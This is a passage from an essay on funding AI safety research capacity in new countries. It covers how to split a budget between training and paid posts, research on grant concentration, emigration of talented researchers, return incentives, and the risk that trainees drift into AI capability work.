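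Much of this still holds, but a small new group no longer has to create everything itself. It can teach BlueDot's course, use ARENA's exercises through TARA or join a hackathon whose organisers elsewhere supply the judges and prizes. In 2026 a political scientist in Bogotá who had never attended a hackathon set one up in six weeks. An organiser can now finish the introductory stages within a year, and is likely to face a shortage of supervisors and paid posts much sooner than in 2023.

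The advice about politicians is less sound now. Filipino volunteers with almost no money were advising legislators on an AI bill by 2026, and governments in many countries are looking for people who understand the subject. A group that waits until it has a long track record may find that the law has already passed. The worry behind the advice is still reasonable, so a young group would do better to offer officials one narrow, carefully checked piece of work, like the Philippine finding about chip classifications, than a national strategy.

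## Dividing a budget between the two strategies

Few funders have to choose only one strategy. A budget of $2 million a year can pay for a handful of senior researchers, several hundred places on courses, or some of each, and the hard part is deciding the proportions. Research-policy scholars have long studied a similar question, whether a science agency gets more from a few large grants or many small ones, and they mostly favour the small ones. However, they nearly always compare ways of dividing money among people who can already do research, and a country new to AI safety has hardly any such people.

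### Few large grants or many small ones

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened more than 3,500 articles and reviewed 92 of them. Nineteen measured whether bigger grants had better results, usually by counting papers and citations. In 17 of these, bigger grants had no better results, worse results, or gains that shrank above a certain grant size. The other two found that bigger grants had better results, but didn't check whether the gains shrank above a certain size.

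The point at which extra money stops helping varies widely. Laboratories funded by one American institute for basic medical research gained little from funding above about $300,000 and published less above $750,000. At another institute, which funds mental health research, returns began to diminish only at around $4.5 million per grant. Grants can also be too small to be useful. Several studies support groups of about five to eight people, or roughly one senior researcher with a full set of juniors.

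Supporters of large grants argue that they pay for equipment, attract staff and spare reviewers from reading many small applications. Critics reply that reviewers are poor at predicting which groups will succeed, and that the head of a very large group ends up managing instead of doing research. Studies of flagship centres give some support to both sides. In Japan, centre-of-excellence grants were associated with higher output in four of eight scientific fields. Among 12 Scandinavian centres, the groups already at the top gained less than less well-known groups. A ministry looking for a flagship might therefore do better with a good but less well-known group.

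The only study from Africa in the review covers 76 research chairs in South Africa, which gave selected professors generous funding. Chair holders published somewhat more than researchers of similar standing who had no chair, but each additional paper cost 22 times as much. A chair may also pay for students and keep a professor in the country, which a count of the holder's papers does not measure.

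Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who held grants from the national science council. They assumed that a researcher's impact is *I* = *a* × *F*^*b*, where *F* is funding, and estimated *b* from the data. If *b* is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact, so the council gets more impact by splitting the money among more researchers.

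For the number of papers, *b* was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology, and 0.84 in chemistry. At 0.4, a researcher with twice the money publishes about 1.3 times as many papers (2^0.4), while two researchers who each have the original amount together publish twice as many. The case for splitting was weaker for citations in chemistry, where the estimate was 1.14, not statistically distinguishable from 1.

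Large grants were no better than smaller ones at producing outstanding papers. Two researchers who each had half the money together produced 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher who had all of it. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, so a grant committee cannot see much of what makes a paper succeed, and funding two people gives it two chances to support a successful one.

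Kieron Flanagan, a science policy lecturer at the University of Manchester, called the finding plausible in Times Higher Education's *Concentrate cash, dilute impact, scientists warn*, even though the study defined impact narrowly. He suspected that arguments for concentrating funding partly reflect the self-interest of the elite researchers who have the most say over it.

A much larger study from Japan reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, analysed 182,810 grants in the life sciences and medicine. They searched the papers that grant holders published over the next six years for "emerging keywords", the index terms whose use was growing fastest in a medical database. Holders of larger grants each produced more of these keywords, but the total rose in step with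 spending only for grants of up to 5 million yen, roughly $30,000. The types of grant that were most productive per yen were small and didn't require an excellent record.

A professor who wants a bigger grant and an agency that wants to give smaller ones can therefore both be right, because a bigger grant achieves more in total but less per yen. However, Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the papers of each project's leader. Large projects employ other researchers who also publish, so the study probably understates what large grants achieve.

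### Why a new field may be different

In Canada and Japan, universities already pay professors' salaries, so a grant only has to cover students and supplies, and a small one can achieve a lot. In a country with no safety researchers, $30,000 might pay for half a year of a junior researcher's time but not for a supervisor. The first senior post costs far more than a small grant, and the money achieves little until it covers the whole cost.

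The studies also count papers, not the supervisors a country needs to build capacity. Fortin and Currie did not measure the training of students, which they thought probably does grow in proportion to funding. If so, the main argument against large grants is weaker for a funder who mostly wants a professor to train people.

More than half of the studies in the review by Aagaard and colleagues are about the United States or Canada, and nearly half cover medicine. Ohniwa and colleagues suggest separate research on developing countries before anyone draws general conclusions. The most useful lesson for a new field is probably that committees are bad at predicting who will do important work. A country with eight promising people therefore has a good reason not to give all its money to one of them.

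### What $500 did for Soviet scientists

Small grants had much larger effects in the former Soviet Union, where public funding for research nearly disappeared after the country collapsed in 1991 and some scientists went unpaid for long periods. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support them. His foundation started with grants of $500, then about a year's salary, for scientists who had published at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988. It paid the grants only four months after announcing them.

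Ganguli (2011) used this rule to measure the effect of the grants in *Saving Soviet Science*, comparing scientists who just qualified, because the earliest of their three papers came out in 1988, with scientists who just missed out because theirs came out in 1987. The two groups had similar careers, so later differences should come mostly from the money. Many eligible scientists never received a grant, so Ganguli adjusted the estimates to reflect the effect on those who did.

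Scientists just below the cutoff published an average of 1.7 papers between 1994 and 1997, and a grant added about 1.9. It added another 2.9 over the following five years. Ganguli estimates that each extra paper cost about $100. Only half of the scientists just below the cutoff were still publishing in 1998–2002, and a grant raised the chance of still publishing by about 40 percentage points.

These figures are imprecise because crossing the cutoff raised a scientist's chance of receiving a grant by only about 13 percentage points. A second method compared everyone who just made the cutoff, whether or not they received a grant, with everyone who just missed it. It gave a smaller effect in the same direction, about 20% more papers a year.

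The grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and funders. In Moscow, they seem to have reduced emigration among scientists who were still publishing. The estimated reduction is 32 percentage points, which looks too large because only about 10% of scientists just below the cutoff in the whole sample emigrated.

The foundation also gave $1,000 to research teams led by the scientists with the strongest records. These leaders published about 8% more than similar scientists without the award, but they were nearly 6 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli thinks the money may have kept them productive long enough to find jobs abroad.

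In the journal version of the study, Ganguli (2017) counts more than 28,000 recipients and concludes that research money can bring high returns where it is scarce relative to the number of trained people. Scientists near the cutoff had published their first papers around 1976 on average. They had colleagues, research questions and some sort of laboratory, but lacked a living wage. The nearest equivalent in AI safety may be the trained people who leave Tokyo because nobody will pay them. A country whose graduates have never done any safety research can't expect a similar result from small grants.

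### A worked budget

The Soviet grants worked so well because they supplied the one thing that was missing. A funder planning an AI safety programme can apply the same idea with simple arithmetic. All the figures in this example except the cost of a junior post are invented.

Suppose a country spends $2 million a year for five years. Training costs $5,000 per person, and one trainee in ten becomes good enough for a research group to hire. A senior researcher costs $200,000 a year and can supervise six juniors. A junior post costs $60,000 a year, which is Koskinen's estimate of what an employer in Japan pays in total for a mid-career researcher. Five suitable people already live in the country.

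A junior researcher needs ability, a supervisor and a salary, and any two of them are useless without the third. The number of filled junior posts after five years is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

- candidates, which is 5 + (trainees a year × 5 years × 0.1)
- supervised places, which is senior researchers × 6
- paid posts

Three plans each cost exactly $2 million a year.

| Plan | Trainees a year | Seniors | Paid junior posts | Candidates after five years | Supervised places | Filled posts |
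|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly training | 300 | 1 | 5 | 155 | 6 | 5 |
| No training | 0 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 24 | 5 |
| Mixed | 24 | 4 | 18 | 17 | 24 | 17 |

The mixed plan fills more than three times as many posts as either of the other plans, yet it spends only 6% of its money on training. The plan that is mostly training leaves 150 capable people without a job, and the plan with no training leaves 15 funded posts empty.

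Training takes so little of the budget because a funder pays for it only once per researcher. Producing a candidate costs $50,000 ($5,000 ÷ 0.1), while employing and supervising one costs about $93,000 every year ($60,000 plus a sixth of a senior's $200,000). Over five years, employing and supervising a researcher costs more than nine times as much as finding and training one.

The success rate of one in ten is a guess and could easily be too high. If only one trainee in 50 reaches research level, the mixed plan produces seven researchers instead of 17. But a funder who noticed this before the first year could switch to 100 trainees, three seniors and 15 posts, and still produce 15 researchers. An error in the success rate matters little if someone checks it early, for example by running one cohort before fixing the rest of the budget.

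Other assumptions matter more. If the country can hire 20 suitable juniors from abroad at no extra cost, the plan with no training fills all 20 of its posts, the mixed plan fills 18, and the plan that is mostly training still fills five. If universities, companies or foreign organisations instead provide as many posts and supervisors as anyone needs, the plan that is mostly training produces 155 researchers, the mixed plan 17, and the plan with no training five. People who disagree about concentration and broad training may be thinking of different countries.

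Few countries can currently rely on others to supply the posts and supervisors. For MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that even organisations with money to hire were so short of supervisors that they chose people who needed almost no supervision.

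Competition for jobs is also growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the evidence on hiring, projects that technical research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is three to four times the field's entire technical staff in the 2025 headcount. A ministry that trains 300 people a year and relies on London employers to hire them would be sending them into a crowded market.

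### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model's most serious omission is researcher quality. It counts every filled post as equal, although a few scientists produce a large share of the important work. The mostly-training plan can choose the best five of its 155 candidates, while the mixed plan has to hire all 17 of its own. If those five are worth more than 17 ordinary researchers, the mostly-training plan may be better even though it fills fewer posts.

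That depends on identifying the best researchers. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but could assess four or five times as many people. A country that trains widely in the hope of finding an exceptional researcher should probably spend some of its money on such trials.

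Differences among senior researchers matter even more, because a senior with a poor research direction can waste six juniors' time as well as their own. The model also assumes that good seniors are available for $200,000, but a country may fail to find one at any price.

The model also assumes that nobody leaves. If a third of those who reach research level emigrate, the mixed plan ends up with 13 researchers. A funder who expects this can bring the total back to 17 by giving up one junior post and using the money to train 36 people a year instead of 24. This works because training is cheap compared with employment.

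Losing a senior does more damage. Three seniors could supervise all 17 juniors in the mixed plan, but if one left, five juniors would have no supervisor. With a fourth senior, the group can lose one and still have 18 supervised places. The fourth senior is expensive insurance at $200,000 a year, but a small country may need a long time to replace a senior who leaves.

The calculation also ends at five years, when the strongest juniors might start to supervise others. A plan with 17 researchers is much more likely to produce the next few senior researchers than a plan with five, although nobody can predict how many.

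### What to buy first

The mixed plan pays for 18 junior posts from the first year, when only five people can fill them. A funder can save a lot of money by adding posts and seniors as candidates appear. If new candidates start work the year after they finish training, the programme grows like this:

| Year | Juniors in post | Seniors needed | Spending, including 24 trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | $620,000 |
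| 2 | 7 | 2 | $940,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | $1,060,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | $1,240,000 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 | $1,560,000 |

The total is $5.4 million instead of $10 million, and the programme still has 17 researchers at the end of the fifth year. The remaining $4.6 million would pay for them and three senior researchers for nearly three more years. Many ministries have to return unspent money at the end of the year, so saving it may work only if a university or foundation holds the funds.

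The search for a senior researcher should begin first because it takes longest. A good candidate may have to finish a contract, move a family or wait for a visa. Meanwhile, the funder can offer posts to the five people who are already suitable, with temporary supervision by video call from abroad. These five cost nothing to train, and they are the people most likely to leave the field before a training course is ready. It is also worth hiring two senior researchers in the first year if the money and candidates are available.

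Training should start early but on a small scale. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, an essay on recruiting people to the field, argues that recruitment may have to happen before research is most urgent, since beginners need time to become useful. Experienced researchers need less time, but they are busier and harder to persuade. But *There should be more AI safety orgs* drew on a hiring round to argue that organisations were already rejecting too many capable applicants and that the field needed more full-time jobs.

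These two arguments are compatible. Training two dozen people a year takes up little of the budget, so a country can start before it has posts for all of them, but training three hundred a year would be a mistake until it knows who will employ them.

Research managers may be the best use of money in the second or third year. They handle junior researchers' everyday problems, which leaves senior researchers more time for scientific judgement. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that managers are among the hardest people to find, but also that a great manager needn't be a great researcher. The search can therefore include people who have run engineering teams or university laboratories, and most countries have some.

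After that, the funder can adjust the split in response to shortages. If a post stays empty for six months for lack of good applicants, the funder should expand training or recruit abroad. If good graduates wait six months for a post, it should train fewer people and pay for more jobs. If every senior researcher already supervises six juniors, it should spend nothing on training or jobs until it finds another supervisor. The six-month limits are arbitrary, but writing them down in advance makes it easier to cut a popular course later.

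### Will beginners trained now still matter?

Some people in the field think it is already too late to train beginners, because AI systems are improving so quickly that someone who starts studying now may never match them as a researcher. One participant in an online debate guessed that this would be true of about half of those who begin serious work on AI safety in the next year. If that is right, a five-year programme would produce people whose work AI can already do better.

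The interviews by MATS Research give the worry some support. Teams at leading AI companies described AI agents that build entire software features, and some said their way of working had changed completely in three years. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for juniors who mainly carry out other people's experiments.

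One reply is that training doesn't take five years. A grant-maker who funds such programmes says that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. But her examples come mostly from places with plenty of experienced mentors. A student in a country with only one supervisor will probably take longer.

AI can surely help many newcomers learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge, as some argue, but they still need good judgement. A beginner who can't recognise a bad experiment gains little from using AI to run experiments faster.

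Others reply that research was never the main benefit, and that people who understand AI do more good by advising governments, explaining the risks to the public and helping countries cooperate. A ministry facing rapid change may well need such people more than papers, but a course for officials and journalists should be funded from a different budget.

Another reason to train people now is that funding may grow. Some people in the field expect new donors, many of them made rich by AI companies, to give much more to AI safety soon. There would then be more money than good people to fund, and a country that had waited to train people would have nobody to put forward. The prediction may be wrong, but training costs little. In the worked example, a year of training for 24 people costs less than one senior researcher.

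The objection does change how a funder should spend the rest. The mixed plan has only 12 researchers by the end of its third year, so a ministry that expects drastic change by then should rely less on students and more on established local scientists who could move to a safety question within months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which does not assume drastic change, similarly concludes that new technical training programmes are still worthwhile mainly if they recruit more senior people or fill particular gaps, such as AI security.

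A country shouldn't stop hiring junior researchers altogether, though. Today's senior researchers learned judgement by doing the work that AI systems are now taking over, and nobody has yet shown another way to learn it. If a funder can afford only a few juniors, it should have them choose and criticise experiments from the start, even if AI agents write most of the code.

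## Keeping researchers, and gaining from those who leave

A country that loses a third of its junior researchers to emigration can replace them fairly cheaply by training more people, but only if those who leave are no better than those who stay. Evidence from India suggests that the very best are the most likely to leave.

### How many of the strongest leave

The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which are elite public engineering universities, admit undergraduates solely by a national exam. About 450,000 people took it in 2010, for fewer than 10,000 places, and a programmer later put that year's names and scores online. In *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration*, Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé (2023) used this data to find out where 2,470 of the highest scorers were by 2018. They found career histories for almost 90% of the group on LinkedIn and similar sites, and assumed that the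 rest had stayed in India.

Nine of the top ten had emigrated, as had 62% of the top 100 and 36% of the top 1,000. The rate for the whole group was 34%, so it rises steeply only near the very top. Most emigrants left to study (73% according to the paper's summary table, 83% according to its text), and about two-thirds went to the United States.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether attending a more prestigious university makes people more likely to leave. Students with the same score often make different choices, such as an unpopular subject at one of the five original IITs or computer science somewhere less famous. Those who attended the original five were 4.2 percentage points more likely to emigrate, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The effect was clearest for doctorates. About 4% of students at other universities left India for a doctorate, and attending one of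 the five more than doubled that share but made no difference to how many left for a job. Some students may have picked a famous campus because they already hoped to go abroad, which would exaggerate the effect.

A name change provided a cleaner test. In June 2012 the engineering college of Banaras Hindu University became an IIT but kept the same staff and curriculum. Its students had enrolled without knowing whether this would happen before they graduated. Among 1,956 people who graduated between 2005 and 2015, the share who went abroad for graduate study within five years rose 5.4 percentage points above the existing trend. The paper gives two figures for the earlier share, 10.5% and 14.1%, so the new name seems to have increased departures by roughly 40 to 50%.

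These results weaken the case for concentrating funding on a few people. The best researchers also tend to have the best opportunities abroad, and a flagship's reputation makes its students easier for foreign universities to recognise. If three leading researchers each had a 62% chance of leaving within eight years, there would be a 95% chance of losing at least one and a 24% chance of losing all three. If each had a 36% chance, those figures would be 74% and 5%. The risk is presumably lower for a professor with a family and a permanent post than for a school-leaver.

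Funders needn't avoid building a prestigious institute, though. Emigration depends much more on ability than on the university's name. The emigration rate differs by 26 percentage points between the top 100 and the top 1,000, while attending an elite campus adds only 4 or 5. A less prestigious institute would keep few extra people and would probably recruit weaker ones.

The timing of recruitment matters more. Most of the emigrants left for graduate school, typically in their early twenties, so an institute that hires only people with doctorates recruits too late to keep them. Its senior researchers could supervise doctoral students at a local university and offer places to undergraduates before they apply abroad. Broad training also leads to departures, because a well-known fellowship helps foreign employers spot talent, but it spreads the losses over more people.

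### Where AI researchers are moving now

The United States has long been the main destination for AI researchers, but it now attracts far fewer of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from Zeki on people outside China who publish AI research or release new models. The number of them moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The country's net gain (arrivals minus departures) fell from 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

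These figures are 12-month averages and appear to be monthly. The table multiplies the 2025 figures by 12 to estimate the change over a year, and compares the result with each country's number of researchers.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Estimated net gain or loss in 2025 | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | +1.8 |
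| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 | +10.8 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 | −3.5 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | −0.6 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −31 | −4.7 |
| Brazil | 11,100 | −43 | −3.9 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −2.7 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | −4.0 |

India's net loss of 4 people per 1,000 is far smaller than the 62% of top exam scorers who left, but the two figures describe different people. Zeki counts people who have already produced research or models, while most of the exam takers left as students, before they had published much. A ministry that tracks only established researchers would therefore miss most of the country's losses.

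*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a report by Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni for the European think tank Interface, covers about 1.6 million AI workers, including many software and data engineers, between April 2024 and September 2025. For the first time in years, more of them moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. Among American workers who changed jobs, the share who took one abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. These findings are compatible with Stanford's figures, because the United States can lose people to Europe and still gain more from India and elsewhere.

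American policy is one likely cause. In September 2025 the government announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Arrivals of Indian students have fallen by 46% in a year, and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%. The share of Chinese-trained people in the AI workforce has also fallen in every major destination that Pal and colleagues examined. In Singapore, for example, it fell from 15.3% to 10.8%, probably in part because China is working hard to bring these workers home.

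Some European countries seem to be keeping more of their own graduates. The share of AI workers who earned their first degree locally rose from 46% to 49.8% in Germany and from 50.2% to 59.1% in Finland. Finland's rise looks too fast to have come from its universities alone, and a drop in arrivals from abroad would also raise the share. The data come from public career profiles, which a language model categorized with 80% accuracy on a test of 100 profiles, so small changes may mean little.

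Highly skilled people in general are also moving between countries less. Their moves fell by 11.6% in 2025, and those by researchers fell by 19%, according to *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026), a report by the consultancy BCG. This evidence is only partly independent of Interface's, because both use data from the company Revelio Labs (BCG's use of it is documented in the Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025*).

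None of these sources separates safety researchers from other AI workers. Still, a country that has been losing graduates to America may now find it easier to keep them, and emigrants worried about their American visas may be more willing to discuss a post at home. London remains a strong competitor, since Britain was among the few countries with a net gain in 2025.

### What a country can gain when people leave

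Emigration can also help the country that people leave. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, concentrates on studies that can separate cause from coincidence, such as those that examine the effects of a sudden change in visa rules. It describes four main benefits: more people study, emigrants send money home, some return with new skills, and others stay abroad but pass on knowledge and contacts.

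The prospect of emigrating can lead more people to train than eventually leave. When the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses, 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there between 2000 and 2006. Over the same period, 113,775 people qualified as nurses in the Philippines. Many of them hoped to emigrate, but most never did, and the country ended up with almost 87,000 more nurses. In India, students and workers learned more computer science when American visas became easier to get, and a 10% rise in what Indians earned in the United States increased IT employment in India by 5.8%.

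This effect depends on hiring and training at a large scale. Foreign hospitals hired nurses by the thousand, and private colleges in the Philippines could open new nursing programmes quickly. Safety organisations abroad hire far fewer people, and a country with two supervisors can't train more researchers just because more students apply. It will train fewer if one of the supervisors emigrates. The effect probably operates in machine learning as a whole, where the prospect of a well-paid job abroad draws students into the field. A safety group can then recruit from those who stay.

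Money sent home also matters little to a tiny field. High academic achievers from five countries, including Ghana and Tonga, earned on average $35,000 to $79,000 a year more after emigrating. Their families may spend some of this money on schooling or a business, which can help a whole region if thousands of emigrants send money home, but twenty researchers' remittances won't finance a laboratory. The researchers could make a difference by giving directly to the field. A quarter of a $79,000 pay rise would cover almost all of one place on a fellowship like Cape Town's.

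Contacts and returning researchers can be valuable even in small numbers. Indian, Chinese, Israeli and Taiwanese engineers abroad helped start IT industries at home with money and knowledge. But Batista and colleagues also cite a survey in which high academic achievers, wherever they lived, very rarely helped companies at home trade or start up. The evidence on research partnerships is also mixed. Chinese scholars who had worked abroad had 7.3% more collaborators than those who hadn't. But when Eastern European countries joined the EU, their scientists collaborated less across borders, because those with foreign links moved away.

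Contacts can even speed up departures. Choudhury and colleagues looked at 39 of their exam takers who entered leading American doctoral or master's programmes in computer science. Each extra professor in a department who came from a student's own IIT was associated with a 30% higher chance that the student chose that department, while professors from other IITs made no difference. An emigrant who becomes a professor in California may draw former classmates there. The same person could supervise a student in Bengaluru by video call, but somebody has to arrange it, and the student needs a desk and a salary.

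Batista and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines. Small, poor countries may lose more. For example, 91% of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates live abroad. Losses can also come before gains. After the EU opened its labour market to Eastern Europeans, productivity at companies in their home countries fell by 6%, then recovered as the companies adjusted. Companies can hire and retrain people, but a research group of four that loses its leader may close before it can do the same.

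### What returning scientists brought with them

Most people who earn a science doctorate abroad don't return home soon afterward. Of the foreigners who earned one in the United States in 2002, 62% were still there five years later; the share was 92% among Chinese graduates and 81% among Indian graduates. Governments therefore sometimes require students to return home as a condition of their scholarships.

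The best-known example is the Fulbright programme, through which the US government pays for foreigners to study there. Its students must spend two years in their home country before they can apply for the visas that would let them settle in the United States. Kahn and MacGarvie (2013), in *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?*, compared 249 Fulbright students who had earned doctorates in science or engineering with 249 foreign students who apparently had no obligation to return. They matched each pair by university department and graduation date and, where possible, by supervisor and home region. They counted how often scientists in each person's home country had cited that person's articles by 2007.

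Scientists in Fulbright students' home countries cited each of the students' articles 113% more often than articles by the comparison group. Batista and colleagues report 90% for the later journal version. For students from poor countries, home citations per article were more than three times as high as for the comparison group. Those who returned to poor countries published fewer papers, but scientists there still cited their work more in total. Kahn and MacGarvie found neither effect consistently for rich countries.

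Fulbright students from countries with weaker science also came to cite American work less and research from home more. They may have turned to questions that mattered locally, as a ministry would hope, or gradually lost touch with the leading groups. Their citations of American work held up for about nine years after the doctorate, which suggests that any loss of contact happens slowly. But AI moves much faster than most sciences, so a returnee in AI safety may need regular visits abroad well before then.

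The comparison isn't a true experiment, because people who accept a scholarship that requires them to return may already have planned to go home. Kahn and MacGarvie acknowledge in an earlier chapter, *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, that the programme doesn't seem to choose students at random. An economist writing on a World Bank blog called that earlier work the least convincing of the studies under discussion. Matching students by department and supervisor removes some of the difference between the groups, but it can't account for whether they already planned to return.

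Researchers who return from abroad may matter most to colleagues who never left. In *Bridging the Gap*, Fry (2023) studied African HIV researchers whom a US government programme had trained in the United States, using their return as a natural experiment to study its effect on the scientists around them. According to Batista and colleagues, publications by scientists who had stayed in Africa rose by 12% because they had better access to knowledge and contacts. Fry argues that the benefit should be greatest for colleagues with no links of their own to leading scientists.

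A second study of the programme, *Return on Returns* (Fry and Ganguli, 2023), compared African scientists in the same field and institution as a returnee with similar scientists elsewhere. The first group published more, especially with foreign co-authors, and won more grants. They also contributed to more policy documents on HIV, a benefit that paper counts do not measure.

The 12% gain is per colleague, so its value depends on where the returnee goes. In a department with 20 people working on related subjects, it adds the equivalent of 2.4 researchers, which is more than the returnee's own work adds. In a group of three, it adds about a third of a researcher. HIV researchers who returned to Africa joined a field that already had local scientists, patients and foreign funding. A safety researcher who returns to a country with several machine learning groups may have a similar effect, but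 one who has no colleagues in related fields can add little beyond their own papers. A funder should therefore usually place returnees in an existing department, even if its professors have never worked on safety.

### Ways to keep people and bring them back

Batista and colleagues advise governments not to restrict emigration and to make return easier, though they note that few researchers have tested which policies work. Governments and universities have several tools, which suit different people.

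A return obligation reliably brings some researchers home, but it has gaps. The Fulbright rule bars people from long-term American visas, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job in London or Toronto. According to the World Bank post, working for an international organisation, such as the World Bank itself, apparently also satisfies the rule. The obligation can also harm those who comply. In earlier work, Kahn and MacGarvie found that scientists who had to return to poorer countries produced less research than their peers, while those from rich countries produced about the same. A safety researcher who spends two years without colleagues or a computing budget may never catch up, so a ministry that requires a return should guarantee a position.

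Bonded scholarships like those Singapore gave its young biologists are weaker in AI, because companies pay enough for graduates to repay the money instead of coming home. Suppose a doctorate costs the government $250,000 and a foreign company offers $200,000 a year more than a national institute. Ignoring tax, 15 months of the extra pay would cover the debt. The bond would then hold only people without such offers, and the strongest students might refuse to sign it. Singapore also built laboratories that its graduates wanted to work in, which is probably the more important part to copy.

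Many European countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, give tax breaks to skilled foreigners. These are easy to administer, but their value depends on a salary that is often too low. On a salary of $60,000 taxed at 30%, a full exemption is worth $18,000 a year, about half of the smallest average gain from emigrating in the five-country survey. A general tax break also goes to every qualifying AI engineer, including those who build advertising systems. A government that wants a dozen safety researchers would spend much less by raising their salaries directly.

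Argentina's research ministry uses a cheaper tool, a fund that helps pay the moving costs of scientists who return permanently. It costs nothing if nobody returns. Few people would move for this money alone, but it can persuade someone who already has a job offer and has children in school.

A university can offer emigrants who don't want to move back a joint appointment, which lets them keep their job abroad and spend part of the year at home. If a senior researcher costs $200,000 a year, two months costs about $33,000, so six professors who each work two months a year cost as much as one full-time professor. If each supervised one student throughout the year, mostly by video call, the six would train as many students as one full-time senior researcher. Students would hear six opinions on what to work on, and the programme would survive the loss of any one professor. But the six would usually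 be away when an experiment failed, so the university would also need a local research manager. Some AI companies might not let their staff take such a post or discuss unpublished work with students.

Joint appointments rely on knowledge crossing borders through personal ties, and the evidence that this happens is mixed. Kahn and MacGarvie cite a study in which scientists who moved gained citations in their new location without losing any in the old one. They also cite patent research showing that inventors living in India cite each other about six times as often as Indian inventors who live far apart. A joint appointment that includes yearly visits and a shared student would probably preserve more of these ties than one that only adds a title to a university website.

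Remote work for a foreign employer lets a researcher stay in the country on a better salary than local institutions can pay. Choudhury and colleagues leave open whether remote work will reduce emigration among top graduates. It costs the home government nothing and suits people with family ties, but it doesn't necessarily build local research capacity. The employer chooses the questions, and the researcher may work alone. Companies may also refuse to let remote staff use their most sensitive models. A local university could offer remote researchers a free desk and an honorary post in return for supervising one student. This would cost very little and might bring half a dozen isolated employees together in something like a department.

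The best way to keep or regain researchers depends mainly on the stage of their careers. Undergraduates need a good doctoral place at home before they apply abroad. Emigrants who have just finished a doctorate may come back for their own team and budget, as many did under China's Young Thousand Talents programme, while a joint appointment suits people with established careers abroad better. If a country can't afford any of these, it should at least keep a list of its emigrants in the field and write to them once a year.

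Foreign employers could also share the cost of the training they benefit from. Batista and colleagues mention "global skill partnerships", a proposal to use public and private money to pay for training in the countries migrants leave. Pilot projects exist, but the approach still needs rigorous evaluation. A safety organisation in London that hires a graduate from Manila could, for instance, pay for the next person's training there. Even a few thousand dollars per hire would matter to groups that run on volunteers.

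### Losing people to other AI work

A country can also lose safety researchers who never emigrate. Some take ordinary software jobs because nobody will pay them to do research, as happened to several people in Tokyo. A more serious worry is that researchers will use their skills to make AI systems more capable, and so hasten the risks they were trained to reduce.

The Brazilian organiser who warned in 2023 that safety training might backfire in this way was relying on a few people he had met and on at least three conversations at a recent conference with people who wanted to build AI apps. He called this evidence anecdotal, and nobody can estimate a rate from it without knowing how many other fellows stayed in safety. One reader replied that the danger now mattered less because AI was already advancing so quickly, and the organiser partly agreed.

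Migration data can't settle the question. Interface's most specialised category includes everyone who researches or applies advanced machine learning, so a person who moves from studying how to control models to making them faster would stay in it and count as a success for the country's AI workforce. Tracking where a programme's alumni later work gives better evidence, but the company's name isn't enough, because the same company may employ one graduate to find dangerous behaviour in a model and another to improve its coding.

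Even a full job description can leave room for argument about whether a job is safety or capability research. Some of the best-known alignment work trained models on people's ratings of their answers, which made them better at following instructions and also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Interpretability research could similarly help engineers build stronger systems. The number of safety programmes found to do harm will therefore range from almost none, if an organiser counts all such work as safety, to many, if a critic counts it all as capability research.

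A fair estimate also needs to account for what people would have done without the training. Suppose a programme teaches 100 machine learning graduates, and five years later 20 work on safety and 15 on making AI more capable. If 12 of those 15 would have done capability work anyway, and none of the 20 would have worked on safety, the programme has added three people to capability work and 20 to safety. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the conclusion. A course that teaches philosophers to code, for example, may be responsible for nearly all of its graduates who become capability engineers, although fewer of its graduates would probably get such jobs.

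Programmes can collect the necessary information cheaply by asking applicants what they will do if rejected, then comparing the later jobs of people they narrowly accepted with those of people they narrowly turned down. With 20 people in each group the comparison would be imprecise, but several programmes could pool their records.

A funder can reduce the risk before the results are in. Arranging paid safety posts for the strongest fellows before their placements end would help, because a company that wants them won't wait long. In a country with no such posts, a graduate who turns down a capability job may end up unemployed. An organiser could also ask graduates to promise to stay in safety, but this would be less useful because the promise would be hard to enforce when experts disagree about what counts as safety work.

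## Paying for posts that last

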